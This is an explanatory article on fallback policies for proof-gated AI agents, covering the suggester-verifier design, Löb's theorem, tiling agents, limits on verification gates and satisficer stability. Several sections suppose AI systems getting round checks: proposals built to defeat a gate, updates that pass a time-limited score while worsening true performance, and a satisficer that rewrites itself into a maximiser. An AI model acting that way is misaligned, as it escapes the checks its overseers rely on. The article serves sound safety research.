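# Fallback and default actions for agents that act only on verified proposals

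## Proof-gated agents and why they need a fallback

A proof-gated agent is a computer system that carries out an action only after checking a formal proof that the action meets some standard. One component, the proposer, searches for an action and its proof. The designers don't need to trust the proposer, which may be very capable, poorly understood or buggy. A second component, the verifier, checks the proof line by line. A fairly short program can do this mechanically, so engineers can hope to get the verifier right even when they cannot understand the proposer.

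A system that steers a vehicle or runs a server has to do something even when it has no proof, if only to stay still. The agent therefore needs a fallback policy, a rule that gives a default action for each observation. The agent takes this action when no proposal passes the verifier.

The idea developed in work on self-modifying AI, where researchers worried that a system might rewrite itself into something worse. The idea still has advocates. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs able to inspect and change themselves should have to attach proofs to their changes, and cites progress in verification and large language models as the reason to revisit it.

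### The suggester-verifier design

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) sets out a formal version called the suggester-verifier architecture, where "suggester" means the proposer. The agent makes one observation o from a finite set O and takes one action a from a finite set A. A policy is any function from O to A. An action includes both what the agent does to the outside world, such as sending a command to a robot arm, and the agent's internal state afterwards. Rewriting the agent's own code therefore counts as an action, and so does leaving it unchanged.

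The expected utility function EU(o, a) gives a number between 0 and 1 for how well things go on average if the agent takes action a after observing o. The agent only needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory, precise enough for proofs to refer to it, and nobody has to compute its values. That definition contains nearly all of the agent's model of its environment.

One decision then runs as follows.

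1. The agent makes observation o.
2. The proposer, written σ, returns either an error value or a pair: an action a and a purported proof about a in a fixed formal theory T. T might be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory.
3. The verifier checks whether the proof is valid and whether it ends in the required statement, the target theorem.
4. If the proof passes, the agent takes action a. If it fails, or if the proposer returned an error, the agent takes the default action π_fb(o).

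The target theorem is

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)),

or in words: given this observation, the proposed action has at least as much expected utility as the default action. Fallenstein and Soares write sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb) for the policy that results from the whole arrangement. Of its ingredients, σ and π_fb have to be programs that actually run, while a definition is enough for EU.

The sign is ≥, so an action that ties with the fallback meets the standard. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes the standard in prose as "more expected utility" than the fallback, but its formula also uses ≥. The default action itself therefore always meets the standard. The interesting question is whether any other action does, and whether the proposer can prove it.

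Fallenstein and Soares concede that it is unrealistic to assume agents reason about the physical world in first-order logic, but they defend the assumption as a starting point. They argue that formal logic, though a poor tool for reasoning about the environment, is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and that a system that needed very high confidence in a property of its next version would probably use it. They also expect many of the same difficulties to arise in frameworks that do not use proofs.

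### A guarantee relative to the fallback

The case for the design is a short argument by cases. Suppose the agent takes the default action. Then it does exactly as well as the fallback policy, because it is following the fallback policy. Suppose instead that it takes some other action a. Then the verifier has checked a proof in T that EU(o, a) is at least EU(o, π_fb(o)), and if the theorems of T are true, the inequality holds. So for every observation,

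EU(o, sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb)(o)) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

Nothing here depends on σ. The proposer could be a generator of random strings, or could be searching for ways to do harm, and the inequality would still stand. (The model treats the proposer as a function that only returns an answer. A proposer that could damage something while it was computing would be a separate problem, which the verifier does nothing about.)

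The argument depends on T and on EU. If the definition of EU describes the world wrongly, a valid proof shows that the action is at least as good as the default in the world described, but the action may be worse in the real world. The proof also compares only expected utilities, so a verified action can still turn out worse than the default would have.

The guarantee is only that the agent's expected utility will be at least that of the default action. If the default has an expected utility of 0.05, the agent is guaranteed only 0.05. A vehicle whose fallback is to keep accelerating therefore has the same formal guarantee as one whose fallback is to brake. The agent resorts to a bad fallback whenever a proof is missing, and the bad fallback also weakens the standard for proposals that do come with a proof, since it is easy to prove that a poor action is no worse than a terrible one.

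Designers therefore have to justify the fallback on grounds outside the formalism. Fallenstein and Soares cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's call for an artificial general intelligence that would be "probably beneficial" and "almost certainly not destructive". They assign the first requirement to the proposer and the second to the fallback policy. They reason that nobody can write down a fallback that solves the world's most pressing problems, but that designers can start with "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester-verifier argument assumes this judgement about the world without supporting it.

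### Why a proof may fail to arrive

The fallback needs attention because there are several different reasons to expect the agent to use it more than rarely.

Sometimes no proposal is worth proving because the default may already be the best action available. If the acceptance rule requires an action to be safe, without comparing it to a default, there can also be no safe action available. Soares makes a related point about agents that build successors: many of the policies a parent could install are unsafe, and only some of the safe ones are provably safe.

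Time is a more common limit. The number of candidate proofs grows very quickly with their length, and any real proposer has a deadline, so it may run out of time before it finds a valid proof. Proposers also make mistakes. The verifier rejects any proof with a faulty step, and the agent then can't take the proposed action, even if the action was fine and a small repair would have made the proof valid.

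Finally, the statement may be true but have no proof in T. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives the classic example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that a sufficiently strong theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), cannot prove a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Because the theory cannot prove the sentence, what the sentence asserts is true.

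In all these situations, the agent has no valid proof, so it takes the default action. It cannot tell from the missing proof whether the proposal was dangerous, late, incorrectly proved, or true but unprovable in T. The fallback therefore has to be reasonable when nothing better exists, and also tolerable when an excellent action was available but the proposer failed to justify it.

Descriptions of proof-gated agents often leave the fallback unspecified. *a simple model of the loebstacle* gives pseudocode for an agent whose actions include "Continue", "Quit" and "Explode". The agent goes through pairs of an action and a utility level, from the highest level down, and returns the first action that Peano arithmetic proves will reach its paired level. If the loop ends without a proof, the agent returns "some default action", but the pseudocode doesn't specify which one.

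### The soundness schema and Löb's theorem

Unprovable truths might look like a curiosity if they were all as contrived as Gödel's sentence. One family of them, however, lies at the centre of the guarantee above, in the clause "if the theorems of T are true". Written as a formula, that clause is the soundness schema:

□_T φ → φ, for every sentence φ.

Here □_T φ abbreviates "T proves φ". In plain words: whatever T proves is so. It is a schema, or template, because it has one instance for each sentence φ. People who reason about T from outside may well accept every instance, and most mathematicians do so for Peano arithmetic without a second thought. The trouble is that T cannot follow them. Löb's theorem, from the 1950s, is the exact statement of the difficulty:

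If T ⊢ (□_T φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The sign ⊢ means "proves". Löb's theorem applies to any theory T strong enough to express basic facts about its own proofs. Such a theory can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. When φ is the falsehood 0 = 1, the quoted statement amounts to the claim that T is consistent. If T proved that claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

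It is tempting to get around this by adding the schema to T as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares show what an agent would get for it. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove the inequality in the target theorem for every observation and every action, which is to say that the default action is always the worst one available. The verifier would let everything through. (T would also be inconsistent, so it would prove everything else too.)

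None of this is a problem for a single agent that makes a single decision, because its designers carry out the argument by cases and the agent only checks proofs. The problem arises when the agent considers building a successor of the same design, because it must then prove inside T what its designers merely assumed about T. This is the Löbian obstacle. If T is ZFC for both parent and successor, the argument that should justify an obviously harmless rewrite fails, and the agent is left with its default action. Later research has partly moved away from proofs for this reason. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility.

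### What no automatic gate can do

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the general case, no gate can accept every good proposal and leave the fallback for hopeless situations only. This result also covers gates that do not use proofs, whereas Löb's theorem concerns a theory that reasons about itself.

Moser and colleagues model an agent as a program p and a proposed update as another program q. A score J, which need not be computable, measures true performance. The gate V takes p and q and returns yes or no. It must be total and computable, meaning it is an algorithm that always halts with an answer. They call the gate sound, or reliable, if it approves only genuine improvements, and complete, or non-conservative, if it approves all of them. No total computable gate is both sound and complete.

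The proof uses a score J(p), which is 1 if program p halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The initial agent p scores 0. Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own code, so there is a program q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate approves q and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either approves a program that is no better than p or rejects a real improvement.

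Even if the gate need not judge every update, no algorithm can always find an improvement when the proposer's list contains one, even if it can read the proposer's code. Moser and colleagues prove this with a list whose first entry outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 if the search does not, and whose other entries are all copies of the old agent. If the search selects the first entry, that entry is not an improvement, and if it passes over the first entry, it misses the only improvement on the list. Randomness does not help either if the gate's error rate must stay at or below one third on every input. Hiding the gate's code from the proposer makes the bad update harder to construct, but the bad update still exists. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not an algorithm in the relevant sense.

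These are worst-case results, and an ordinary proposer working on ordinary problems may never produce a program that contradicts its own gate. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the ingredients are classical and that the theorem about V is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm decides non-trivial questions about what programs do. It is trivial to make a gate sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. But the theorems imply that an agent that refuses to risk bad approvals must accept that it will sometimes reject good proposals.

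Proof-gated agents make this choice. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that checks proofs in a sound system never approves a non-improvement but misses infinitely many genuine improvements. A computer can list every pair (p, q) that such a gate would ever accept by going through all proofs, but it cannot list every true improvement. An improvement requires that p scores 0, which may mean that p runs forever without an answer, and no finite amount of watching can confirm that in general. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to its list would give a complete list of improvements, which no computer can produce.

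Moser and colleagues require strict improvement, whereas the target theorem of Fallenstein and Soares allows ties. The argument still applies to this weaker requirement, because when q itself scores 0, a proof that q is at least as good as p is again a proof that p scores 0. However, a single suggester-verifier agent with finite sets of observations and actions has only finitely many target theorems, so the infinitely many missed improvements accumulate across agents and environments.

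### What bounded evaluation restores

The impossibility no longer applies if the gate uses a score it can always finish computing. Moser and colleagues limit how many steps each candidate may run, how many candidates there are, and how long the proposer may take to produce each one. The gate can then simulate every candidate and return the first that beats the current agent. This search always halts. It returns only candidates that improve on the current agent's time-limited score, and it finds one whenever the proposals that arrive within the limits include one. The self-contradicting program is no longer a threat, because it must run the gate before it can do the opposite of what the gate decides. The gate takes longer than any candidate may run, so the program times out and scores 0.

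The price is that the time-limited score is a stand-in for the true one, and the two can move in opposite directions. Moser and colleagues give a construction with no adversary and no self-reference in it. With four tasks, it looks like this:

| Program | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
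| After update 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each update beats its predecessor on the time-limited score, so the gate accepts it, but each update also makes the agent worse in ways the score doesn't measure. This is the same weakness of a relative guarantee, except that the loss now builds up over several rounds. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-running the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss in this example. They leave open how fast such drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

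Default actions also have a smaller role in the bounded setting, where they handle timeouts. To extend the result to agents that interact with an environment over a fixed number of steps, Moser and colleagues limit the computation an agent may use at each step and have it play a fixed default action if it hasn't answered within that limit. Without the limit and the default, a single step could run forever and the agent's score might not be computable. With them, and with finitely many observations and exact rational probabilities and rewards, the score is a finite sum. The default action then becomes part of what the gate measures, since an agent that keeps running out of time earns whatever the default action earns.

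### Three kinds of fallback

The definition of sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb) allows π_fb to be any program that turns an observation into an action. Three choices stand out.

The simplest fallback policy returns a null action, meant to amount to doing nothing, whatever the agent observes. This is the "do nothing" of Fallenstein and Soares. It normally leaves the agent running, so the proposer can try again at the next observation.

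Shutdown goes further because the agent stops operating, and its operators, if anyone, decide what happens next. It fits the same definition because an action includes the agent's internal state afterwards, and being switched off is one such state.

The remaining choice is a conservative controller, a simple control program that responds to what it observes and that engineers have verified in advance. It is meant to keep the system inside a recoverable set, the states from which the controller can keep it safe from then on. A null action takes almost no work to specify, while a conservative controller may take more verification work than anything else in the agent. The early work on tiling agents, which concerned when an agent can approve successors that resemble itself, took the easier option and wrote the null outcome ∅ into the acceptance rule as an alternative to reaching the goal.

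## The null outcome in the first tiling agents

The null outcome comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. In *Greetings from the Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2013) introduced it as an account of a key open problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he then ran. An agent "tiles" if it approves building highly similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve similar agents, like a repeating pattern on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked what a parent agent would have to prove about a child before building it.

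Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why the paper uses proofs. If every rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a million rewrites give about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, a longer chain of proofs adds no risk. He released the paper as an unreviewed draft that might contain mathematical errors.

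### A puzzle with two registers

A small puzzle illustrates the parent's problem. Two registers (memory cells that each hold a number) start at 0. The agent earns $20 if the registers end up holding two numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, which are 2 and 6. It earns $0 if the registers stay untouched and loses $1,000 for any other result.

| Final contents | Sum | Product | Payout | Outcome |
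|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 12 | $20 | goal reached (G) |
| 0 and 0, untouched | 0 | 0 | $0 | null outcome (∅) |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 15 | −$1,000 | neither |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 12 | −$1,000 | neither |

One penalty cancels out fifty wins, so an agent that guesses would have to be right about 98% of the time to break even. An agent that writes to the registers only after proving that its numbers are correct can't end up below $0, assuming its proofs are sound.

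The example needs the penalty for wrong answers. If wrong answers also paid $0 and the designers counted them as harmless, every possible result would be either G or ∅, so requiring one of the two would exclude nothing.

### Why the parent settles for "∅ or G"

Suppose the parent, A₁, leaves the puzzle to a child, A₀. The child reasons in a theory T₀ and takes an action only if T₀ proves that the action achieves G. Ideally the parent, reasoning in a theory T₁, would prove that building the child achieves G.

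The parent can prove part of this by reading the child's code, which shows that the child never writes anything without a proof. But the child may not find a proof, in which case it writes nothing. To rule this out, the parent would have to show that the child's search will succeed. The obvious way to do so is for the parent to find the proof itself, but then it might as well fill in the registers without the child.

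In general, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want to avoid making a parent predict exactly what its child will do, because a child that predictable can hardly be cleverer than the parent. They call the requirement to do without such predictions the Vingean principle. In their formalism, the parent proves statements about all the actions the child could take, without working out which one it will choose.

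That leaves the parent with a weaker conclusion. Here do(b) means "the child takes action b", □₀ φ means "T₀ proves φ", and ∨ means "or". The parent assumes that it builds the child and reasons as follows.

1. The child acts only on proofs. For every action b available to the child, do(b) → □₀(do(b) → G).
2. The child's proofs are trustworthy. If T₀ proves do(b) → G, then do(b) → G is true. So any action the child takes achieves G.
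3. If the child takes no action, the result is ∅.
4. The child either takes an action or takes none. In the first case the result is G, in the second it is ∅.

The parent has therefore proved

build(A₀) → (∅ ∨ G).

In the register example, building the child will therefore earn either $20 or $0. The parent has ruled out the $1,000 penalty without knowing that the answer is 2 and 6.

The derivation also limits the damage an untrusted proposer can do inside the child. In ordinary logic, extra information never invalidates a proof, so a proposer that hides what it knows can't make the verifier accept something it should have rejected. At worst, hiding information leaves the child with no proof and a result of ∅. Yudkowsky warns that this protection does not carry over to expected-utility criteria, because new evidence can turn a good bet into a bad one.

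### The standard repeats, but the theories weaken

The child had to prove G, but the parent accepted a lower standard and proved only ∅ ∨ G. It might seem that each earlier generation would have to accept an even lower standard.

The standard drops only once. Suppose a grandparent considers building the parent, whose actions now need a proof of ∅ ∨ G. The grandparent goes through the same four steps. If the parent acts, the result is ∅ ∨ G, and if it doesn't, the result is ∅. Together these give ∅ ∨ (∅ ∨ G), which is equivalent to ∅ ∨ G. Designers can therefore give every generation the same rule: take an action b only after proving do(b) → (∅ ∨ G).

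The Löbian obstacle arises in step 2. The parent has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that T₀ proves it, so T₁ must prove the soundness schema for T₀. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can't prove its own soundness schema, so each parent needs a stronger theory than its child. An agent that starts n steps above some base theory can pass this trust down n times before reaching the base.

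Starting at an infinite level doesn't help either. One can index theories by ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. For example, a parent at the first infinite level has to give its child a theory at some finite level, and the levels then count down through the finite numbers.

The weaker theories also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and every strategy eventually kills every hydra. For any particular height, Peano arithmetic proves that every strategy kills hydras of that height, but it can't prove the general statement covering all heights. A theory one step up can prove it, because it can rely on Peano arithmetic's proofs for all heights at once. If a task depends on the general statement, a parent with the stronger theory might complete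 it while a child with the weaker one finds no proof and does nothing.

Despite the descent, each generation is guaranteed to reach ∅ or G, but later generations can prove less and will probably reach ∅ more often.

One way to relax the acceptance rule ends up making every action acceptable. Under this rule, an action is safe if it leads to ∅ ∨ G, and acceptable if it is either safe or provably acceptable. This seems to let a parent approve a child's action without having to go from "provable" to "true". But the definition makes "if this action is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable" true for every action, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof that every action is acceptable. In the register example, the agent could write 3 and 5 and incur the penalty. It is hard to avoid this problem without either losing strength or accepting every action, although Yudkowsky and Herreshoff find technical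 constructions that do.

### What the parent must prove about inaction

Step 3 is easy to pass over, but the derivation fails without it. As a formula, the parent must prove

build(A₀) → ((for every b, not do(b)) → ∅).

This formula is a proof obligation on the child's fallback policy, which is to take a null action. It states that the null action leads to the null outcome. Steps 1 and 2 don't imply this, because they concern only the actions the child takes when it doesn't fall back. A child with a perfect verifier and sound axioms could still do harm if its null action had bad effects.

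Yudkowsky and Herreshoff support the lemma by having the parent inspect the child's motor circuitry, the hardware through which its decisions affect the world. If that circuitry does nothing unless it receives a command, and the child issues a command only when it has a valid proof, then a child without a proof does not affect its surroundings. The same inspection helps with step 1, since the parent also needs to know that no command can reach the circuitry without a proof.

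The registers make the proof of the lemma short. Both start at 0, and only a write can change them. The child can write only through a particular circuit, which does nothing without a command. If the child sends no command, the registers stay at 0 and the payout is $0.

Each of these premises could be false. A badly designed circuit might write a stray value when the power comes on, or the child might affect the registers through a route that its designers left off the list of actions. In both cases the child would incur the penalty despite having taken "no action" in the formal sense. The lemma is therefore only as reliable as the list of actions. It also assumes that nobody else is writing to the registers, and such assumptions often fail in a changing world.

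However, the lemma is a claim about hardware and surroundings, so it doesn't require the parent to trust the child's theory, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply. If the hardware stays the same when the parent rewrites the child's software, the parent can reuse most of the argument and would need to recheck only the part about which signals count as commands.

The lemma also doesn't establish that ∅ is good enough. Designers decide that when they choose what to count as ∅. If leaving the registers untouched cost $500, a designer could still call that the null outcome, and the derivation would still hold. The parent would then have a valid proof that the child will either earn $20 or lose $500.

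### Agents that pass by doing nothing

An agent that never acts satisfies the criterion. Suppose the parent considers a child with no proposer, or one with its motor wires cut. This child takes no action, so by the lemma the result is ∅. Since ∅ implies ∅ ∨ G, the parent may build the child.

Such a child is also easier to approve than a useful one. The parent can skip steps 1 and 2, because there are no actions to justify and no proofs to trust. Even a parent that uses the same theory as its child can complete this argument, whereas the Löbian obstacle blocks the argument for a working child. If the parent takes the first construction it can prove acceptable, there is some reason to expect a useless one. The criterion does not rank G above ∅, so it does not counteract this tendency.

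A less obvious case is a successor with extra goals. Suppose the child must prove that an action achieves both G and some further condition B. Any such action achieves G, so the parent can still prove that the child's actions are acceptable. The child will find fewer actions that qualify, and when it finds none it does nothing.

If the added condition B requires the larger number to be in the first register, the child can still write 6 and 2 and earn the $20. But if B requires at least one of the numbers to be odd, no action can achieve both G and B, because the only numbers that solve the puzzle are 2 and 6. A sound child with this rule will never write anything. The parent may still approve it, and can do so without detecting that the two conditions conflict.

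Extra conditions also tend to accumulate. A child that must prove "∅, or both G and B" can approve a grandchild that adds a third condition C, but it generally can't approve one that drops B and pursues G alone, since that grandchild might achieve G without B. Over many generations the goal can therefore get narrower, and returning to the original goal is hard. The theories also weaken over these generations, so later agents have to prove more using weaker theories.

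This is an odd result for a theory of agents that preserve their goals. MIRI's abstract of the paper describes the repeating pattern as including "similarity of the offspring's goals". The criterion ensures similarity in only one direction. Whatever counts as success for the child must also count as success for the parent, unless the child does nothing, but the child may be indifferent to most of the ways the parent could have succeeded.

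The criterion works as protection against disaster, at least within its assumptions, because a chain of increasingly timid agents never incurs the $1,000 penalty. Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating risk concerned catastrophic failure, and failing to earn $20 is not a catastrophe. But the criterion is inadequate as a rule for choosing which agent to build, because it treats a successor that solves the puzzle and one that ignores it as equally acceptable.

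The criterion in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper is a case of satisficing, which means accepting anything that meets a fixed standard. Yudkowsky says satisficing is "too weak" for agents with limited computing power. He adds that such agents can't maximise either, because they can't examine every option. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a rule under which an agent swaps its current program for a better one, but Yudkowsky considers it underspecified. He defends the paper as a way to state these difficulties precisely, and compares it to working out how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power before trying to build a real chess computer. The abstract leaves open the problem of finding a fundamental decision criterion for self-modifying probabilistic agents.

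## Acceptance rules that compare an action with the default

An agent that acts only on a proof of ∅ ∨ G can't take a small risk for a large gain, and it has no reason to prefer solving the puzzle to ignoring it. Expected utility puts every outcome on one scale, so an agent can weigh a risk against a gain. Designers then have to choose the minimum expected utility for accepting an action, which can be a fixed number or the expected utility of the default action.

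### Three rules side by side

The simplest child in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper follows a goal rule, acting only on a proof that the action reaches the goal and otherwise doing nothing. A threshold criterion requires a proof that the action's expected utility is at least some fixed level θ. A comparison criterion, which the suggester-verifier design uses, requires a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default action. Soares calls agents that use this criterion "meliorizing", which roughly means "improving".

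| Rule | What the proposer must prove | What the agent does without a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Goal rule | do(a) → G | null action |
| Threshold criterion | EU(o, a) ≥ θ | null action |
| Comparison criterion | EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)) | default action π_fb(o) |

The goal rule needs a harmless default, but whether it accepts a proposal depends only on whether the proposal reaches the goal.

The target theorem of the threshold criterion also omits the default, so a proposer can prove that an action is worth at least θ without knowing what would happen if the agent did nothing. But the agent's guarantee is only the lower of θ and the value of the null action, so designers still have to examine the null action. If they set θ without doing so, the agent can lose value by acting or by not acting. Suppose θ is $0. If doing nothing is worth $10, the agent may take an action worth $1 and lose $9.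 If doing nothing is worth −$500, the agent will turn down an action worth −$100 and lose $400.

The comparison criterion avoids both mistakes, provided that the definition of EU is right and the proposer can find the proofs. But it also requires that T be able to prove things about the default's expected utility, which takes a model of how the world behaves when the agent follows its fallback. Even a null action needs such a model, because the world keeps changing while the agent does nothing.

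### How a bad default lowers the standard

The register puzzle pays $20 for the right numbers, $0 for untouched registers and −$1,000 for anything else. Suppose a proposed write has a probability p of being right. Its expected value in dollars is

20p − 1000(1 − p) = 1020p − 1000.

If the default action is worth d dollars, the comparison criterion accepts the write when 1020p − 1000 ≥ d, or

p ≥ (1000 + d) / 1020.

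| Value of the default | Probability of success a proposal needs |
|---|---|
| $20 | 100% |
| $10 | 99.0% |
| $0 | 98.0% |
| −$500 | 49.0% |
| −$900 | 9.8% |
| −$1,000 | 0% |

If the default is worth $0, a proposal needs a success probability of at least 1000/1020, or about 98%, to pass. If the default is worth −$500, about 49% is enough, so a proposal can pass even if it is more likely than not to incur the full penalty.

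Fallenstein and Soares measure utility from 0 to 1 instead of in dollars. If −$1,000 becomes 0 and $20 becomes 1, a default worth $0 has a utility of 1000/1020. On this scale, the required probability of success equals the default's expected utility.

The comparison criterion correctly accepts a poor gamble when the default is terrible. If the default loses $500, a write with a 60% chance of success is better on average, with an expected value of −$388. The mistake was installing that default, which also lets a proposer that searches little submit the 60% write, when a longer search might have found one with a 99% chance.

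A mistake about the default's value has a similar effect. Suppose the default is worth $0, but the definition of EU assigns it −$500. A write with a 50% chance of success is worth −$490, so it passes, and the agent loses $490 in expectation. If the definition overvalues the default instead, the agent rejects useful actions and stays with a default that is worth less than its assigned value. Undervaluing the default is the more dangerous mistake in this puzzle because it allows the agent to gamble.

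Expected utility also weakens one of the goal rule's protections. A write with a 99% chance of success fails the goal rule, since nobody can prove that it reaches the goal. It passes the comparison criterion against a $0 default, because its expected utility is $9.80. An agent that makes a hundred independent writes like this earns $980 on average, but it has about a 63% chance of incurring the $1,000 penalty at least once. Each proof correctly shows that the write is better than the default on average, but doesn't rule out the penalty. Designers who want to rule it out have to keep the goal rule or write a much larger penalty into the utility function.

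### "At least" or "strictly more"

If designers replace ≥ with > in the target theorem, actions that tie with the default no longer pass. The agent can still take the default action, because it does that whenever it has no proof, but it can no longer make neutral changes. For example, the strict rule rejects a successor that behaves identically but runs on a different computer, because switching to it ties with staying put. An advantage of the strict rule is that it prevents a long series of pointless rewrites, any of which might carry a risk that the definition of EU leaves out.

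The choice matters more for a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. Its fallback is to stay as it is and keep searching for proofs. Fallenstein and Soares show why such a machine can't prove that any action is strictly better than this fallback. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and if the theory were inconsistent, it might accept any action its proposer suggested, including the best one possible. It therefore can't rule out that staying the same leads to the best possible result, which no other action could strictly improve on.

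Under a rule that uses ≥, an action could still pass if the machine proved it equivalent to staying the same, or as good as any action could be. Few useful rewrites are likely to meet either condition.

### Why a satisficer can approve a maximiser

An agent with a threshold criterion is a satisficer, because it accepts anything that reaches θ. Whether it remains one after rewriting itself depends on whether satisficing is reflectively stable. A property of a decision system is reflectively stable if systems with that property approve only replacements that also have it. This differs from reflective consistency, which requires only that a system can approve building one like itself.

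A satisficer is reflectively consistent. It can approve another satisficer with the same θ if it can show that building one has an expected utility of at least θ. It can also approve a maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, on the same condition, so being a satisficer is not reflectively stable. A paperclip maximiser's desire for paperclips is normally stable, since a replacement that didn't want paperclips would probably make fewer of them.

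A satisficer can accept a maximiser's choice, but not always the reverse. Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, traces this to the difference between > and ≥. A maximiser picks policy p over policy q when p has strictly more expected utility. A satisficer in effect scores each policy 1 if it reaches the threshold θ and 0 if it doesn't. This score never falls as expected utility rises, so p scores at least as well as q, and the satisficer can accept p. But a satisficer may also choose an action that just reaches θ when a better one is available, and a maximiser can't accept that.

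The same reasoning applies to meliorizing agents, with the default's expected utility in place of θ. At a given observation, such an agent may approve another meliorizing agent, a maximiser, or a successor that always follows the old fallback policy.

### Armstrong's argument that satisficers become maximisers

Permission to become a maximiser is one thing and a tendency to do so is another. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues for the tendency. His example is an agent that values paperclips and has a target of nine in expectation. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it can stop, whereas a maximiser would go on squeezing paperclips out of the universe. That difference makes satisficers look safer. Armstrong argues that it may not last:

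1. A maximiser gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, because it always makes the best choice and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong sets aside cases where others punish agents for being maximisers.)
2. If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by turning into a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to carry out the strategy.
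3. The strategy may be complicated, while a self-improving agent may find it simple to rewrite itself.
4. Rewriting itself is then the easier way to reach the target.

Armstrong concludes that designers should assume a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximiser, unless it has very well-designed rules against this kind of move.

Several commenters on the argument asked why a satisficer already on course to reach its target would change. Armstrong replied that an agent content to remain a satisficer forever might never get anything done, whereas becoming a maximiser would itself be an action that met the target. That reply works when the satisficer's current course falls short. Another commenter pointed out that in that case the satisficer could make the decisions a maximiser would make without rewriting itself.

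A commenter, BruceyB, answered with a case in which the rewrite does matter. Sally the satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because it meets her target. Before the toss, her expected total is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

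Sally's trouble comes from judging each move separately. In updateless decision theory, as Demski and colleagues describe it, an agent makes the choice it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. An updateless Sally would plan before the toss to refuse the 9, so she wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Demski and colleagues similarly prove that maximisers that choose a whole policy at once never strictly prefer one that involves self-modification. The proof assumes that utility depends only on outward behaviour, so an unmodified agent that behaves the same way does equally well. This is only modestly reassuring about Sally, since on the show she now behaves outwardly like a maximiser. Elsewhere, if several strategies reach her target, she can still choose among them by whatever tie-breaking rule she had before.

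Other critics disputed Armstrong's definition of a satisficer. His satisficer caps expected utility, so it would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, a gamble whose expected value is ten paperclips. If designers instead cap the utility of each outcome at nine paperclips, that gamble becomes almost worthless and the agent prefers a guaranteed nine. Such an agent gains nothing by switching to maximising paperclips without a cap. Armstrong answered that it is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and that it might obsessively recount its paperclips to be sure of them. He and his critic eventually agreed that much of the dispute was about words.

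One objection is that the argument focuses too much on self-modification. Even if a satisficer were banned from modifying itself, it could reach its target by building a separate maximiser to gather resources, and that maximiser might continue after the satisficer had stopped.

The replies weaken the claim that satisficers will generally want to become maximisers. In particular, an agent that can already reach its target has no need to. But satisficing still permits the change, and that is enough to cause trouble in a proof-gated agent, where an untrusted proposer chooses which of the acceptable actions to submit.

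### What a verified default changes

Suppose Sally's designers have verified that her default, staying as she is, is harmless and worth 8.5 paperclips. Under a threshold criterion with θ = 9, staying as she is fails, and the rewrite may be the only proposal that can pass. Under the comparison criterion the standard is 8.5, so staying as she is passes and Sally no longer has to become a maximiser to meet it. In this respect, comparing proposals with a verified default answers Armstrong's objection.

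It doesn't stop the verifier from approving the maximiser, because 9 is more than 8.5. What the designers have verified about the default applies only while the agent follows it, and an agent that has become a maximiser no longer does. If the definition of EU omits something important, the maximiser may also do far more damage than the default would. Armstrong worries that highly optimised policies, such as a maximiser's, tend to have dangerous side effects that nobody expected.

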